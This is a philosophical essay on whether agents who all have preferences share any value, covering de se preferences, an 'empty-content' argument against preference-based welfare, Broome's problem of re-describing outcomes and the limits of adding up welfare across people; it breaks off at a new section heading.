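# Do Agents Share Preferences? The Empty-Content Objection to Preference-Based Welfare and Its Consequences for Aggregation

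## What a preference is, and what it means to share one

According to preference-based theories of welfare, people's lives go better when they get what they prefer. Preference utilitarians add that the right act is the one that produces the most preference satisfaction overall. Welfare economists often use a similar idea to judge policies. Critics answer that having preferences does not determine what an agent prefers. Everybody has preferences, but it does not follow that any two people value the same thing, or that their satisfactions are amounts of a common quantity that can be added up. "Empty-content objection" is a label for this answer, which combines points from several authors. Its strength depends on what a preference is and on what it takes for two agents to share one.

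### An agent, two alternatives and a ranking

A preference relates an agent to two alternatives, one of which the agent ranks above the other. The notation x ≻ᵢ y means that agent i prefers x to y. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines preferences as subjective comparative evaluations. This definition excludes beliefs about matters of fact, which are not evaluations; claims that x is simply better than y, for nobody in particular, which are not subjective; and plain desires for x, which have only one object and so are not comparative.

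*Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being* (Greaves and Lederman 2016) uses an example to show why a theory of welfare should consider how a person ranks her options. Someone strongly wants a good job and weakly wants a new bicycle. If her welfare depended on the number of desires she satisfies, the job and the bicycle would improve her life equally, since each satisfies one desire. Using her ranking gives the right answer, that the job improves her life more, because she ranks having the job without the bicycle above having the bicycle without the job.

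Logicians place few conditions on the preference relation. An agent cannot prefer x to y and also y to x, but may be indifferent between them. Most theorists add that a rational agent's ranking is complete (of any two alternatives, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent) and transitive (an agent who ranks x at least as high as y, and y at least as high as z, ranks x at least as high as z). These conditions do not restrict what an agent ranks highest, so a person who consistently sought out pain could meet all of them.

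The content of a preference is what the agent ranks, as distinct from the fact that the agent ranks it and from the cause of that ranking. It is easy to describe content too coarsely. Economists often let people rank bundles of goods, such as wood and bricks, but whether someone prefers the wood depends on whether they plan to keep warm, build a shelter or make a sculpture. Suppose two customers both take the wood, one to burn it and the other to carve it. Their preferences have the same content if we treat them as rankings of goods, but not if we treat them as rankings of results. Philosophers usually avoid this problem by letting agents rank states of affairs or, at the limit, possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be.

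To want something is to prefer its being so to its not being so. By the definition in Zinke's *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, the world satisfies a preference that p just in case p. The agent need not know that p or feel anything. If a woman at sea wants her brother's operation to succeed and it does, her preference is satisfied even if she never hears of it. A whole ranking has no single moment of satisfaction, but an outcome satisfies the agent better the higher it stands in the ranking. Satisfaction in this sense is only contingently linked to the contentment that the everyday word suggests, though people do often enjoy learning that they got what they wanted.

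### Choosing, ranking and having reasons

The account so far relies on the word "ranks", which people use for rather different things. Hausman (2012), in *Preferences, Comparative Evaluations, and Reasons*, found four concepts of preference in ordinary English. Two of them matter little for welfare theory as economists practise it. One is enjoying something more, as when Hausman's dog "prefers" ground beef, and the other is favouring some applicants, as when a hiring rule gives "racial preferences". The remaining two are choice and comparative judgement.

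On the choice reading, to prefer soup to salad is just to be disposed to take the soup when you know both are on offer. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference this way and dropping mental states from economics. In the simplest construction, an observer counts x as at least as good as y for an agent if the agent picks x from some set of options that also contains y. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, use "behaviourism" for the general view that preferences are only constructs that redescribe what people do. This view has the advantage of requiring no access to anyone's mind, and it applies easily to committees, animals and machines.

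It also has two well-known difficulties. First, choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. A student chooses a degree partly because of where she expects it to lead, so two students can make the same choice while ranking the possible outcomes quite differently. Second, people have preferences about things they cannot choose. Greaves and Lederman borrow an example from the economist Kenneth Arrow, of someone who is sick and would prefer to be well, although nothing can make them well. A theory of welfare that could not account for this preference would be inadequate.

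Dietrich and List defend the rival view, mentalism, on which preferences are real phenomena with the same standing as the unobservable entities of physics, such as electrons. Hausman's version is that a preference, in economics, is a total comparative evaluation, a judgement of which alternative is better once the agent has taken into account everything he or she thinks relevant. His illustration is Margaret Thatcher, who might object to government health care on ideological grounds and yet see political reasons to bolster the National Health Service. To arrive at a preference she has to adjudicate between the two. (Functionalists take a position in between, and identify preferences by the role they play in evaluating options and motivating action, whatever they consist in.)

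Once Thatcher has adjudicated, though, her ranking contains only the verdict, without the reasons for it. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, a paper on how AI systems and institutions represent what people value, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) make this objection to preference orderings in general. When someone puts career ahead of relationships, the ordering is the same whether the person is ambitious or is giving in to social pressure. An ordering also can't easily record that somebody values honesty because it makes trust possible. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue similarly that people construct their preferences out of reasons and evaluative concepts, so a bare ranking misses much of the meaning of the values behind it.

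Both papers use the word "thick" for what is missing. A thin concept of preference records only a ranking or a choice, so the behaviourist's preferences and the mentalist's are both thin. A thick concept also includes the reasons and evaluative descriptions behind the ranking. The thick concept is more informative, but the theorems of economics and decision theory are about thin preferences. So, for the most part, is the theory of welfare that philosophers have built on them, which treats preference as the ordinary mental attitude but uses only the agent's ranking.

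### The theory of welfare, and what it replaced

According to the preference-satisfaction theory, an agent is better off exactly to the extent that their preferences are satisfied. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, stresses that this is a claim about what welfare consists in. Someone who thinks only that people tend to know what is good for them may also consult people's preferences, but as evidence of what is good for them.

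Hardly anyone defends the theory for all actual preferences. Greaves and Lederman discuss three standard counterexamples, each of which has led theorists to restrict which preferences count. First, people give to charity because they prefer that others do well, but satisfying such preferences does not seem to make the donor's own life better, so theorists count only self-regarding preferences. Second, someone may prefer ice cream to pie, pie to cake and cake to ice cream, but nobody's welfare can be cyclic in this way, so theorists count only the preferences a person would have if rational. Third, Ahmed prefers leaving home at six to leaving at half past because he wrongly believes he must leave at six to catch the seven o'clock train. He would still catch it if he left at half past, and he likes being at home, so theorists count only the preferences a person would have if informed.

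Greaves and Lederman insist that "rational" must not include a view of what is worth having. If a theorist excludes a preference for counting blades of grass because such a life is worthless, the theory is relying on some other account of the good instead of on preferences. Edelman and colleagues doubt that anyone can define rationality without such a view, since even deciding what counts as full information takes a normative judgement from outside the preferences. Fumagalli reports the same objection from other critics. He defends a moderate version, on which preferences may count even if they are incompletely informed and partly inconsistent, and the amount of information required varies with the person and the choice. John Harsanyi, an economist who did much to shape preference utilitarianism, wanted a stricter filter that would exclude "clearly antisocial" preferences such as sadism,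 envy and malice. Others reply that this is a moral filter and doesn't belong in an account of what is good for the person who has the preference. Unlike Harsanyi's filter, transitivity and information requirements do not directly rule out any content, so a theorist who relies on them alone leaves the content of preferences entirely to the people who have them.

Many economists and philosophers saw that openness as a strength. Nineteenth-century economists largely agreed that people pursue pleasure, and that a person prefers x to y because x yields more of it. Irving Fisher in 1892 and Vilfredo Pareto in 1909 attacked this view on grounds of method. Pareto argued that nobody could measure pleasure accurately, so social scientists should confine themselves to the order in which people rank things. In the 1930s John Hicks and R. G. D. Allen wanted to rid economics of hedonism completely. Frank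 Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, showed how to recover magnitudes of a kind from rankings of lotteries, but the new "utility" was only a numerical representation of preference and had nothing to do with pleasure. Utilitarian philosophers had relied on the old notion of utility as pleasure, and as it came into doubt they turned to the satisfaction of preferences instead. This foundation also has some appeal of its own, since it is hard to deny that getting what one wants is, other things equal, good for one.

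Something went missing in the exchange. If welfare is pleasure, then there is at least one kind of thing that goes up and down in everybody, and a hedonist can try to compare people by, for instance, the similarity of their brain states. (Whether that would succeed is another matter, since comparing the feelings of different people is notoriously hard.) Greaves and Lederman distinguish two kinds of comparison that any theory of welfare should allow:

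- A level comparison is a judgement that one person is better off than another. Either of these two philosophers is better off than the average slave was in ancient Rome.
- A unit comparison is a judgement that one person gains or loses more than another. Donald gives $5 to a charity that supplies mosquito nets, and he loses far less by it than a child in a malarial region can expect to gain from the net.

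Most people readily accept both judgements, and Donald gives the money because he accepts the second. Utilitarian addition needs unit comparisons above all, because it requires weighing one person's gain against another's loss. But the preference-satisfaction theorist starts with separate rankings for Emily and Faruk. These rankings don't determine how a position on hers compares with a position on his, and any numbers that represent each ranking have their own zero and unit. It is natural to hope that Emily and Faruk nevertheless share some preference.

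### Four ways to share a preference

When people say that two agents share a preference, they may mean any of the following.

1. A common outcome: both want the same state of the world, as when two neighbours want the river to stay clean.
2. Parallel wants: each wants the same thing for itself, as when two people each want to be healthy.
3. A common wish for satisfaction: each wants its own preferences satisfied, whatever they are.
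4. A bare capacity: both have preferences.

In English, two people who want different outcomes can sound as if they want the same one. "Mira and Tom both want to be healthy" has the same grammar as "Mira and Tom both want the river to stay clean", but Mira wants Mira to be healthy and Tom wants Tom to be. The standard way to describe the difference comes from *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se* (Lewis 1979). Lewis defines a proposition as a set of possible worlds, so a proposition is either true for everybody in a world or false for everybody in it. His typical examples of desires *de se*, or about oneself, are wanting to be healthy, wealthy and wise. He argues that a person with such a desire wants to have a certain property, which one inhabitant of a world can have and another can lack.

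Lewis uses the story of two gods to argue that not every such desire can be restated as a desire for some proposition to be true. One god lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest and throws down thunderbolts. They know every proposition that is true of their world and want exactly that world, but neither knows which god he is, and neither much cares. If one of them then comes to want to be the god on the tallest mountain, he wants something more than he did before. But he doesn't want any further proposition to be true, because he already wanted every proposition that is true at his world. If the other god came to want the same, the two would agree completely about how the world should be and would want the same property, but only one of them would have it.

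Ferrante (2008), in *“Chooser dependant” preferences, and attitudes de se*, applies the same point to people, using Amartya Sen's garden party puzzle. A guest would be delighted if the host put him in the most comfortable chair but would not rush to take it himself. Sen is the 1998 Nobel laureate in economics, and Ferrante suggests that he might be content for "the 1998 laureate" to take the best chair and still feel uneasy at the thought "I take the best chair". On this analysis, part of what the guest ranks is which person in the situation he is.

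Greaves and Lederman formalise the idea using centred worlds, which are pairs (w, i) of a possible world w and an individual i in it, the "centre". A self-locating preference is a ranking of such pairs. When Makena, in their example, prefers eating meat to eating fish, she ranks the pair of Makena and a world where Makena eats meat above the pair of Makena and an otherwise similar world where Makena eats fish. She can also rank pairs with somebody else at the centre, and such extended preferences are the basis of one well-known attempt to compare welfare. Nolan (2005), in *Selfless Desires*, objects to Lewis that many of our desires rank outcomes in which we do not exist and so cannot be the centre. This is a serious problem for a general theory of desire, but it matters less for wants such as health, which only someone who exists can have satisfied.

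We can use centred worlds to see when sharing a preference guarantees joint satisfaction. Let P be the set of pairs that have the property both agents want. A world w satisfies Mira's want if (w, Mira) is in P, and it satisfies Tom's if (w, Tom) is in P. If the property is living in a world where the river is clean, whether a pair belongs to P depends on w alone, so every world that satisfies Mira also satisfies Tom. If the property is being healthy, some worlds satisfy Mira but not Tom. Lewis's crusader, who would like to live in a world without avoidable misery, has a want of the first kind, and his snob, who would like to live in a better part of town, has one of the second. Two crusaders must get what they want together or not at all, but one snob can get what he wants without the other, for example if only one house is for sale there.

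Even the crusaders' guarantee covers only the preference they share. Zinke describes an engaged couple, Ann and Ben, who are planning a honeymoon and can afford only one trip. Both want to go together, but she prefers the mountains and he prefers the sea, so no trip gives both of them the destination they prefer. People can also want the same outcome for different reasons. Two people may want the local hospital to stay open, one because she needs treatment there and the other because he sells lunches to the staff. Keeping it open satisfies both, but on a thick concept of preference they don't quite share a preference. If the council offered to move the hospital across town and run a free bus for patients, she might be happy with the plan, but he would not be.

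Kant gave an example of the confusion long before anyone drew the distinction in these terms. Francis I of France and the Emperor Charles V both wanted Milan, and in *The Critique of Practical Reason* (1788) Kant recalls the pledge Francis supposedly gave: "What my brother Charles wishes that I wish also." Kant is criticizing philosophers who call the desire for happiness a universal practical law because everyone has it. He says such a law would lead to the opposite of harmony, because "the will of all has not one and the same object", and each person's object is his own private welfare.

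Francis's pledge is true if it means that he and Charles have parallel wants. Each wants to be the one who holds Milan, and the set of pairs in which the centre holds Milan is the same for both. The pledge is false if it means that they want the same outcome, because Francis prefers the worlds where he has the city to those where Charles has it, and Charles prefers the reverse. No world gives each of them sole possession. If Francis had wanted Charles to have Milan, they would have wanted the same outcome and had no conflict over the city.

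Mira and Tom each want to be healthy, and the contents of their preferences are related in the same way as those of the two monarchs. Their preferences do not normally conflict, because one person's recovery does not normally make another person ill, and a decent hospital can treat them both. But if the hospital had only one dose of the medicine they need, they would become rivals without any change in what either of them wants. Whether parallel wants conflict therefore depends on facts outside the preferences (how many doses there are) and on the property itself (two people can both be healthy, but they cannot both be the sole ruler of Milan). Kant allows that private ends may accidentally accord, but he adds that even complete agreement about the objects of pleasure would be contingent, and so could not yield a law. Satisfying both preferences requires less than a law. An accidental accord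 is enough while it lasts, though sharing a preference does not guarantee one.

A common wish for satisfaction does not give everyone the same aim either, though it looks more promising. Kant makes a similar point about happiness. He grants that every finite rational being necessarily wishes to be happy, but says that happiness is only a general name that "determines nothing specifically", and that each person's own feeling decides where he is to place it. Likewise, Francis wants Francis's preferences satisfied and Charles wants Charles's satisfied, which is again a self-locating want, and satisfying each man would require, among other things, that he get Milan. Mira's and Tom's wishes for satisfaction lead back in the same way to Mira's health and Tom's.

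The wish can be fulfilled without anybody getting what they now prefer. Zinke points out that preferences and the world can be made to fit by changing either one, and imagines a preference adjustment machine that deletes an agent's unsatisfied preferences and installs strong preferences for whatever happens to be the case. If Francis went through it while Charles held Milan, he would come out strongly preferring that Charles rule the city. If everybody went through it, they would all want the world as it already is, but they would share that preferred outcome only because the machine had made them want it. Zinke expects most people to recoil from the idea, and doubts that preference utilitarians can explain why on their own terms, since what seems wrong with the machine has to do with autonomy rather than a lack of satisfaction.

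The bare capacity to have preferences does not depend on what an agent prefers. If Francis and Charles both have preferences, then each ranks some things above others, and this would still be true if they both wanted Charles to rule Milan or if neither had heard of Milan. Having preferences does not even entail wanting them satisfied. A smoker may prefer a cigarette to no cigarette and wish that this preference would go unsatisfied, and on the choice reading a committee has preferences without wishing for anything. A hermit who wants no duchy and takes no interest in his health shares preferences, in this sense, with Mira, Tom and both monarchs, because he too prefers some things to others.

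## The argument that shared preferences say too little

The hermit, Mira, Tom and the two monarchs all rank some things above others, and on the preference-satisfaction theory they need nothing more in order to have lives that go well or badly. Critics think this is too little to show that they share any value, and too little to justify adding up their satisfactions. No one author gives the whole argument, but the pieces fit together in six steps. ("Welfare subject" means anything whose life can go better or worse for it.)

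1. An agent's welfare consists in getting whatever the agent prefers.
2. The theory does not limit what an agent can prefer.
3. So the only thing that all welfare subjects must have in common is that each has a ranking.
4. A ranking, as such, has no particular content.
5. So the fact that all agents have preferences does not show that there is anything they all value.
6. Nor does it show that there is a common quantity, present in each agent, that we could add up.

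Steps 5 and 6 are both conclusions, but the first four steps alone support only step 5.

### Testing the steps

Step 1 is the preference-satisfaction theory, which many people reject. Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, reject it because some preferences are not self-interested and others rest on false beliefs. Critics who use the six-step argument need not believe step 1 either, because they assume it only to see what follows from their opponents' view.

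Giving up step 1 avoids the conclusions. On the evidential view, which Hausman and McPherson favour, preferences are only evidence of what is good for people, and only when people seek their own benefit and judge it well. Welfare could then be the same thing for everyone. But anyone who takes this view has to explain what preferences are evidence of, and that explanation comes from somewhere other than the preferences. Hausman thinks platitudes are enough, for example that health, happiness and enjoyment generally contribute to welfare. Fumagalli replies that such platitudes give no guidance in the many cases where theories of welfare disagree, and that without some theory it is hard to establish whether preferences are reliable evidence.

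Step 2 needs a qualification, because the theory usually counts only self-regarding preferences. This restricts their content to the agent's own life, but leaves open what kind of life the agent prefers. In *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, Voorhoeve imagines Paul, who would rather be a struggling artist than a successful banker, and Rob, who would rather be the banker. Both preferences are self-regarding, and Voorhoeve supposes that the men would hold them after ideal deliberation with all the relevant information.

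Better information might bring people like Paul and Rob to agree if there is something for preferences to get right. Philips, in *Preference Satisfaction and the Good*, argues that theorists who restrict the theory to rational preferences already assume there is. They discard preferences that rest on false beliefs or weak imagination because they think those preferences are mistaken, and if preferences can be mistaken, some things must be better to prefer than others. Philips borrows a thought from Plato's *Euthyphro* to say that "we rationally prefer it because it is good for us."

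A preference theorist has an answer in simple cases. Ahmed, who leaves too early for his train, is making a mistake by his own standards, so we can correct him without any view about what is worth wanting. This answer fits some of Philips's other cases less well. Some very depressed people may want above all to stay in bed and be left alone, and others prefer not to be joyful because they feel unworthy of happiness. These people may have no facts wrong. Anyone who still calls their preferences mistaken is relying on a good that does not depend on preferences, and so abandons the theory. A preference theorist therefore has to accept step 2 in its qualified form.

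In step 3 the important word is "must". People may in fact have a great deal in common, and Philips suggests some candidates: love, the experience of beauty, excitement, the use of one's talents. The theory would apply just as well to agents who wanted none of these. (Some philosophers argue that we could not recognise a creature as having preferences at all unless it shared many of our values. If they are right, welfare subjects have more in common than step 3 allows, but the extra comes from a theory of interpretation.)

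Step 4 is false on one reading. Every ranking ranks something, so no actual ranking is empty. What the argument needs is that there is no content that every ranking has, and this is true. The difference is one of logical order. Nearly everyone speaks a language, but there is no language that nearly everyone speaks. Writing V(i, x) for "agent i values x", the point is that

∀i ∃x V(i, x) does not entail ∃x ∀i V(i, x).

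Step 5 only denies that entailment, so it is safe. It is also modest, because everyone could still value the same thing. We would just have to learn this by looking at what people prefer, rather than from the fact that they prefer something. Proposing satisfaction itself as the shared object does not help, because Francis and Charles each want their own satisfaction.

### Wanting different things, and wanting them more

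Suppose that Paul and Rob share no values. Rob would be mildly sorry to lose his place at the bank, and Paul would be devastated to give up painting. Most of us would say that Paul wants his kind of life more than Rob wants his, without supposing that art and banking have anything in common. Preferences for unrelated things might still differ in strength, just as a sack of feathers and a bar of lead can differ in mass though they are made of different materials.

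Agreement would not supply the quantity either. If both men wanted the river to stay clean, each would rank the clean river above the dirty one, and from the two rankings we could not tell which of them stood to gain more. So shared content is neither necessary nor sufficient for a common quantity, and step 6 does not follow from step 5. A critic who wants step 6 needs a further premise, which has to concern how much structure preferences have and not what they are preferences for. It might read:

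5a. A preference has no feature, apart from its place in the agent's own ranking, that we could use to compare one agent's gain with another's.

Given 5a, the conclusion about adding follows, since separate rankings like Emily's and Faruk's do not settle whose gain is larger. Someone who thinks preferences are just dispositions to choose will find 5a hard to deny, but a mentalist can deny it more easily. If preferences are real states of mind, they may have a strength that the ranking leaves out, though the mentalist would have to explain what this strength is and how to detect it.

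Philips has a different reason for doubting that satisfactions can be added together. He complains that utility theorists write "Let P stand for preference" and start looking for axioms without settling what counts as one preference. He compares a rural gardener, who has few preferences and satisfies most of them, with an urban professional, who has many more and satisfies a smaller share of them. The gardener is better off if we measure the proportion of preferences satisfied, but the professional is better off if we subtract the number frustrated from the number satisfied. Philips thinks utility theory gives us no way to choose between these measures.

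This is a serious objection to any theory that counts satisfied preferences. It is less serious for a theory that uses each woman's ranking of whole lives, since that requires no counting. But if the gardener and the professional each rank their own life first, both have what they most prefer, and we still do not know which of them is better off, or whether the question has an answer.

### One word for several jobs

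In the 1970s Amartya Sen objected that economists use a single preference ordering to represent a person's interests, her welfare, her idea of what ought to be done and her actual choices. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, commenting on Sen's work, observed that economists use the concept of preference as the basis for theories of behaviour, of welfare and of rationality. An ordering that works well for one of these purposes may work badly for the others. A man who gives up his seat on the last bus has chosen to walk home, but it would be odd to infer that walking is better for him.

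The complaint matters here because "all agents have preferences" is most plausible when a preference is only a disposition to choose, which even a committee can have. But "it is good for an agent to get what it prefers" is most plausible when a preference is a considered judgement about one's own life. Many people would agree with both claims. Together they support a conclusion about all agents only if "preference" means the same thing in both, and it is difficult to find one meaning that makes both plausible.

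Fumagalli considers the related charge that informed-preference theories depend on several conflicting conceptions of preference. He grants that defenders must specify which conception they mean and justify it. But he thinks the requirements of information and consistency already rule out some conceptions. Transitivity, for example, makes sense only if preferences are comparative. He also denies that one conception has to serve every purpose. Behaviourist conceptions apply to more agents, while mentalist ones may be more informative about welfare, so economists may choose whichever suits their model or policy.

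That seems fair when the task is to assess one person's welfare, but it helps less when we want to add up welfare across agents. If we used dispositions to choose for the committee and considered judgements for its members, we would have no reason to think that satisfying the committee and satisfying a member produced amounts of the same thing. Fumagalli does not claim otherwise. His defence is mainly about individual welfare, and he sets interpersonal comparison aside as a further complication that has no bearing on the merits of the theory.

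### Sagoff's charge, and what economists answered

The philosopher Mark Sagoff has long criticized the use of preferences in environmental policy. In the abstract of *Should Preferences Count?*, Sagoff (1994) calls the concept of preference "neither clear nor useful" and finds little relationship between satisfying people's preferences and increasing their well-being. Economists often measure a preference by willingness to pay, the most a person would give up to get something. In *Environmental economics and the conflation of value and benefit*, Sagoff (2000) argues that willingness to pay correlates with no conception of the good except willingness to pay itself. If that is right, the economist's claim that satisfying preferences increases welfare is close to a tautology, because it would mean only that satisfying preferences satisfies preferences.

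*Welfare Economic Dogmas* (Cookson 1996) is an economist's reply to another of Sagoff's papers, *Four Dogmas of Environmental Economics* (1994). Cookson reads Sagoff as presenting economists with a dilemma. People's choices sometimes express values that have little to do with their own welfare, as when someone donates to protect a wilderness she will never visit. If economists include such values in a person's utility function, their case for satisfying preferences becomes circular, because they can no longer claim that satisfying preferences promotes welfare. If they exclude these values, they ignore the considerations that Sagoff thinks most important in environmental policy.

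Cookson argues that economists should not include these values "unless welfare economics changes its name." He says welfare economists are supposed to inform political decisions, not make them, so citizens can weigh their moral and religious values separately. He admits that keeping them separate is hard in practice because existing surveys cannot distinguish values that concern a person's welfare from those that do not. Another reply to Sagoff, in the magazine Resources, recommends including these values, a policy that Sagoff calls circular. It presents economists' ability to estimate "nonuse values", such as the value people place on merely knowing that an unspoiled area exists, as an advantage because ethical concerns can then enter the calculation.

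Both replies concern which preferences to include, and neither explains why satisfying even a self-regarding preference should be good for the person who has it. Cookson distinguishes subjectivists, who hold that preferences are the only ultimate source of value, from objectivists, who hold that preferences are often a good measure of it. Objectivists avoid the charge of tautology but must explain what the value is that preferences measure. Whether the charge applies to subjectivists depends on what they mean by "welfare". Fumagalli notes that some economists use the word only as a technical term for people's preference rankings. For them, the claim linking preferences to welfare is a harmless tautology, but they cannot offer it as a reason for adopting a policy.

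Fumagalli's claim is about what welfare consists in, and Hausman and others deny it without misusing the word "welfare". The charge of tautology therefore fails against the philosophical theory, though it has some force against economists who shift from the technical sense of "welfare" to the ordinary one. The objection about content is unaffected, because a theory can make a substantive claim about welfare without implying anything about what people prefer.

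### Empty on purpose

Some defenders of the theory willingly call it empty. In a passage that Voorhoeve quotes, Richard Arneson describes the good, on his preference-based conception, as "an empty basket that is filled for each individual" in line with that person's considered evaluations. Arneson considers this a strength of the theory. Citizens of a pluralistic society disagree about what makes a life good, and they need a public standard of welfare that each can recognise as covering the things she wants for herself, weighted as she would weight them. The standard should also avoid endorsing one reasonable conception of welfare over another. A government that used Arneson's standard could help Paul paint and Rob pursue banking without taking a position on which has the better idea of how to live.

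This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a theory of welfare should list what is worth having, but it does not answer step 5. Arneson's standard suits people who disagree about the good because it does not require them to share a value. So the fact that the standard applies to all of them is not evidence that they share one.

Fumagalli reaches a similar conclusion in answering the charge of "dubious normative commitments", namely that a state of affairs does not become good for someone simply because that person, well informed and on reflection, prefers it. He first distinguishes fundamental constituents of welfare from intermediate ones, which are good for us because of their connection with something fundamental. Someone can therefore hold that satisfying informed preferences constitutes welfare while accepting that it does so through different intermediate goods in different contexts,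 and without listing them all. He also points out that critics tend to focus on contested cases, such as preferences about matters remote from one's own life, when many cases are uncontested and rival theories have contested cases too.

These replies may well show that the theory is a reasonable view about one person's good. The distinction between fundamental and intermediate constituents also helps to show where the theory lacks content. Paul and Rob have the same good at the fundamental level, the satisfaction of their informed preferences, but at the intermediate level one has painting and the other has banking. We would have to look at the intermediate level for a value they share.

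Voorhoeve raises a problem for neutrality that arises even with a single person. People care which preferences they have, and their preferences change. If Paul went to business school, he might come out with a banker's tastes and regard a successful career in banking as the best life he could have. He now thinks that life much worse than painting, and he doesn't want to become someone who would enjoy it. Arneson would fill the basket according to Paul's considered evaluations, but Paul the artist and Paul the future banker would fill it differently. Judging by the later preferences neglects Paul's present interest in shaping what he will care about, while judging by the present ones means assessing the banker's life by values he may by then find alien. Voorhoeve concludes that any measure based on preferences will have one of these drawbacks, and suggests looking for a more substantive measure.

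### How finely to describe what people want

Whether Paul and Rob want different things, as we have assumed so far, depends on how we describe what they want. Both want a good life and success at their work, and they disagree only when we ask what work. Philips's list is general in the same way. Most people would agree that they want love, excitement and the use of their talents, but they want them in some balance. Someone might prefer more love to more excitement up to a point, and more excitement after that, and the list doesn't determine where that point is.

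One might conclude that coarse agreement is always hollow and that fine detail reveals the truth. Two examples in Voorhoeve count against this:

- Two hedonists have different tastes. One likes music and takes no pleasure in food, and the other enjoys a good meal and takes no pleasure in music. They would choose differently on almost any evening out, but both rank everything by the pleasure it yields.
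- Two gourmands enjoy exactly the same dishes to the same extent. One of them would like to lose his taste for fine dining and acquire a taste for music, and the other would not. They agree about every item on the menu and disagree about what sort of person to be.

A common description is evidence of a common value only if an agent could have preferences that didn't fit it. The hedonists share a value, even though we have to describe it in general terms to see it, and an agent who ranked lives by the art they contained would not fit the description "pleasure". But every agent's preferences fit the description "a good life", since on the preference-satisfaction theory a good life for an agent is whatever life the agent ranks highest, so that description is not evidence that agents share a value.

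A version of this problem is familiar in decision theory, where it affects consistency itself. John Broome's *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993) begins with the view, which goes back to David Hume, that no single preference can be irrational, not even a preference for the destruction of the world over the scratching of one's finger. Extreme Humeans add nothing to this view, while moderate Humeans add that some patterns of preference, such as intransitive ones, are irrational. Preference-satisfaction theorists who screen preferences only for information and consistency are moderate Humeans in much this sense.

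Broome argued that this moderate position is unstable, using the example of Maurice, which Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, sets out in detail. Maurice prefers staying at home (H) to visiting Rome (R), because cities bore him. He prefers Rome to mountaineering (M), because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because it would be cowardly to stay at home when he could be climbing. His preferences go in a circle:

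H ≻ R ≻ M ≻ H.

Maurice's reasons make sense, so it seems harsh to call him irrational. The usual solution is to describe his options more finely. Staying at home when the alternative is Rome (H_R) is one outcome, and staying at home when the alternative is mountaineering (H_M) is another, because only the latter is cowardly. His ranking is then

H_R ≻ R ≻ M ≻ H_M,

and the circle has gone.

But the same trick works for everyone. Filipović imagines an investor, Herb, whose only aim is a high return. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat, only because he hates certain shares when he sees them next to certain others. If we split "Fiat" into "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen", Herb's preferences are transitive too. We can make any cycle A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A transitive by splitting A according to the alternative.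 Transitivity therefore rules out no preferences if people may divide outcomes as finely as they like.

Broome's remedy is to limit which differences count. On one version, two outcomes are distinct only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. On the other, we may distinguish outcomes as we please, but rationality requires indifference between them unless they differ in such a way. Cowardice might be such a difference, but being next to Volkswagen on a list presumably isn't. Both versions require us to judge particular preferences irrational in themselves, which a Humean cannot accept. Broome concludes that the moderate Humean "must either become extreme or cease to be a Humean" (quoted in Mamou 2018, *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*).

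A preference-satisfaction theorist who wants to be neutral about content has the same choice. If the theorist places no limit on how finely options may be described, consistency rules out no pattern of choices, and any pattern could count as the rational ranking that welfare subjects were supposed to share. If the theorist does set a limit, the theory includes a view about which differences are worth caring about. But that view adds very little content. Paul and Rob may both be rationally required not to care what their shares sit next to, but this shared indifference brings them no closer on painting and banking, so step 5 stands.

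The philosopher James Dreier tried to rescue the moderate position by proposing that we ask people about choices they could never face. If Maurice prefers H_R to R and R to M, transitivity commits him to preferring H_R to M. He can't actually choose between those two, because once mountaineering is on offer, the alternative to staying at home is no longer Rome. But he can imagine the choice without the cowardice, and if he would still rather climb, his preferences are intransitive after all. Filipović objects that Herb could also supply matching hypothetical preferences, so he would pass the test.

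Mamou thinks that the moderate Humean never had a problem, because decision theorists assume from the start that the description of a choice includes everything relevant to the agent. That leaves nothing to split afterwards, and the question of which descriptions are legitimate belongs to a separate theory. Filipović replies that Herb cares very much what the Fiat shares are being compared with, so by Mamou's standard the comparison belongs in the description and Herb passes again.

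Filipović is not satisfied with Broome's limits either. Suppose that Maurice goes mountaineering to avoid feeling silly rather than to avoid cowardice, because at home he would watch a documentary about mountains just after refusing to climb one. If feeling silly is enough to make staying at home a different outcome, it is hard to see why Herb's hatred is not. If it isn't enough, Maurice may wonder why he should ignore something that he minds. To decide such cases, Broome would need a list of the feelings that rationality allows. Filipović suggests that we stop splitting outcomes and accept that transitivity is required in some domains and not in others. On that view, rational agents need not even have transitive rankings in common.

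Economists mostly deal with the problem case by case. Cookson grants that a model of rational choice can represent any preferences if outcomes can be redescribed without restriction, but adds that in practice the available data and the analyst's judgement restrict redescription considerably. Fumagalli describes a more systematic method, due to the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel. They count one option as unambiguously better for a person than another if the person never chooses the other when the first is available. Where someone's choices vary with "ancillary conditions", meaning features of the situation that affect behaviour but that the analyst does not consider relevant to welfare, they usually treat it as indeterminate which option is better for that person. Fumagalli points out that this method does not assume that people have a hidden, perfectly consistent set of preferences.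 However, the analyst must first decide which features are ancillary. For example, an economist who treats the order of dishes on a menu as ancillary has already assumed that getting the dish listed first does not in itself make a diner better off.

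## What is needed to add up preferences

An economist could know exactly how two people rank every option, under descriptions that everyone accepts, and still be unable to add up their satisfactions. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of modern utilitarianism, admitted that one man's happiness will never be another man's and that "you might as well pretend to add 20 apples to 20 pears" (quoted in Binmore 2009, *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*), but he recommended adding anyway. Decision theorists have since worked out what the numbers attached to one person's preferences mean, which makes it easier to see what is missing when there are two people.

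### One person's numbers

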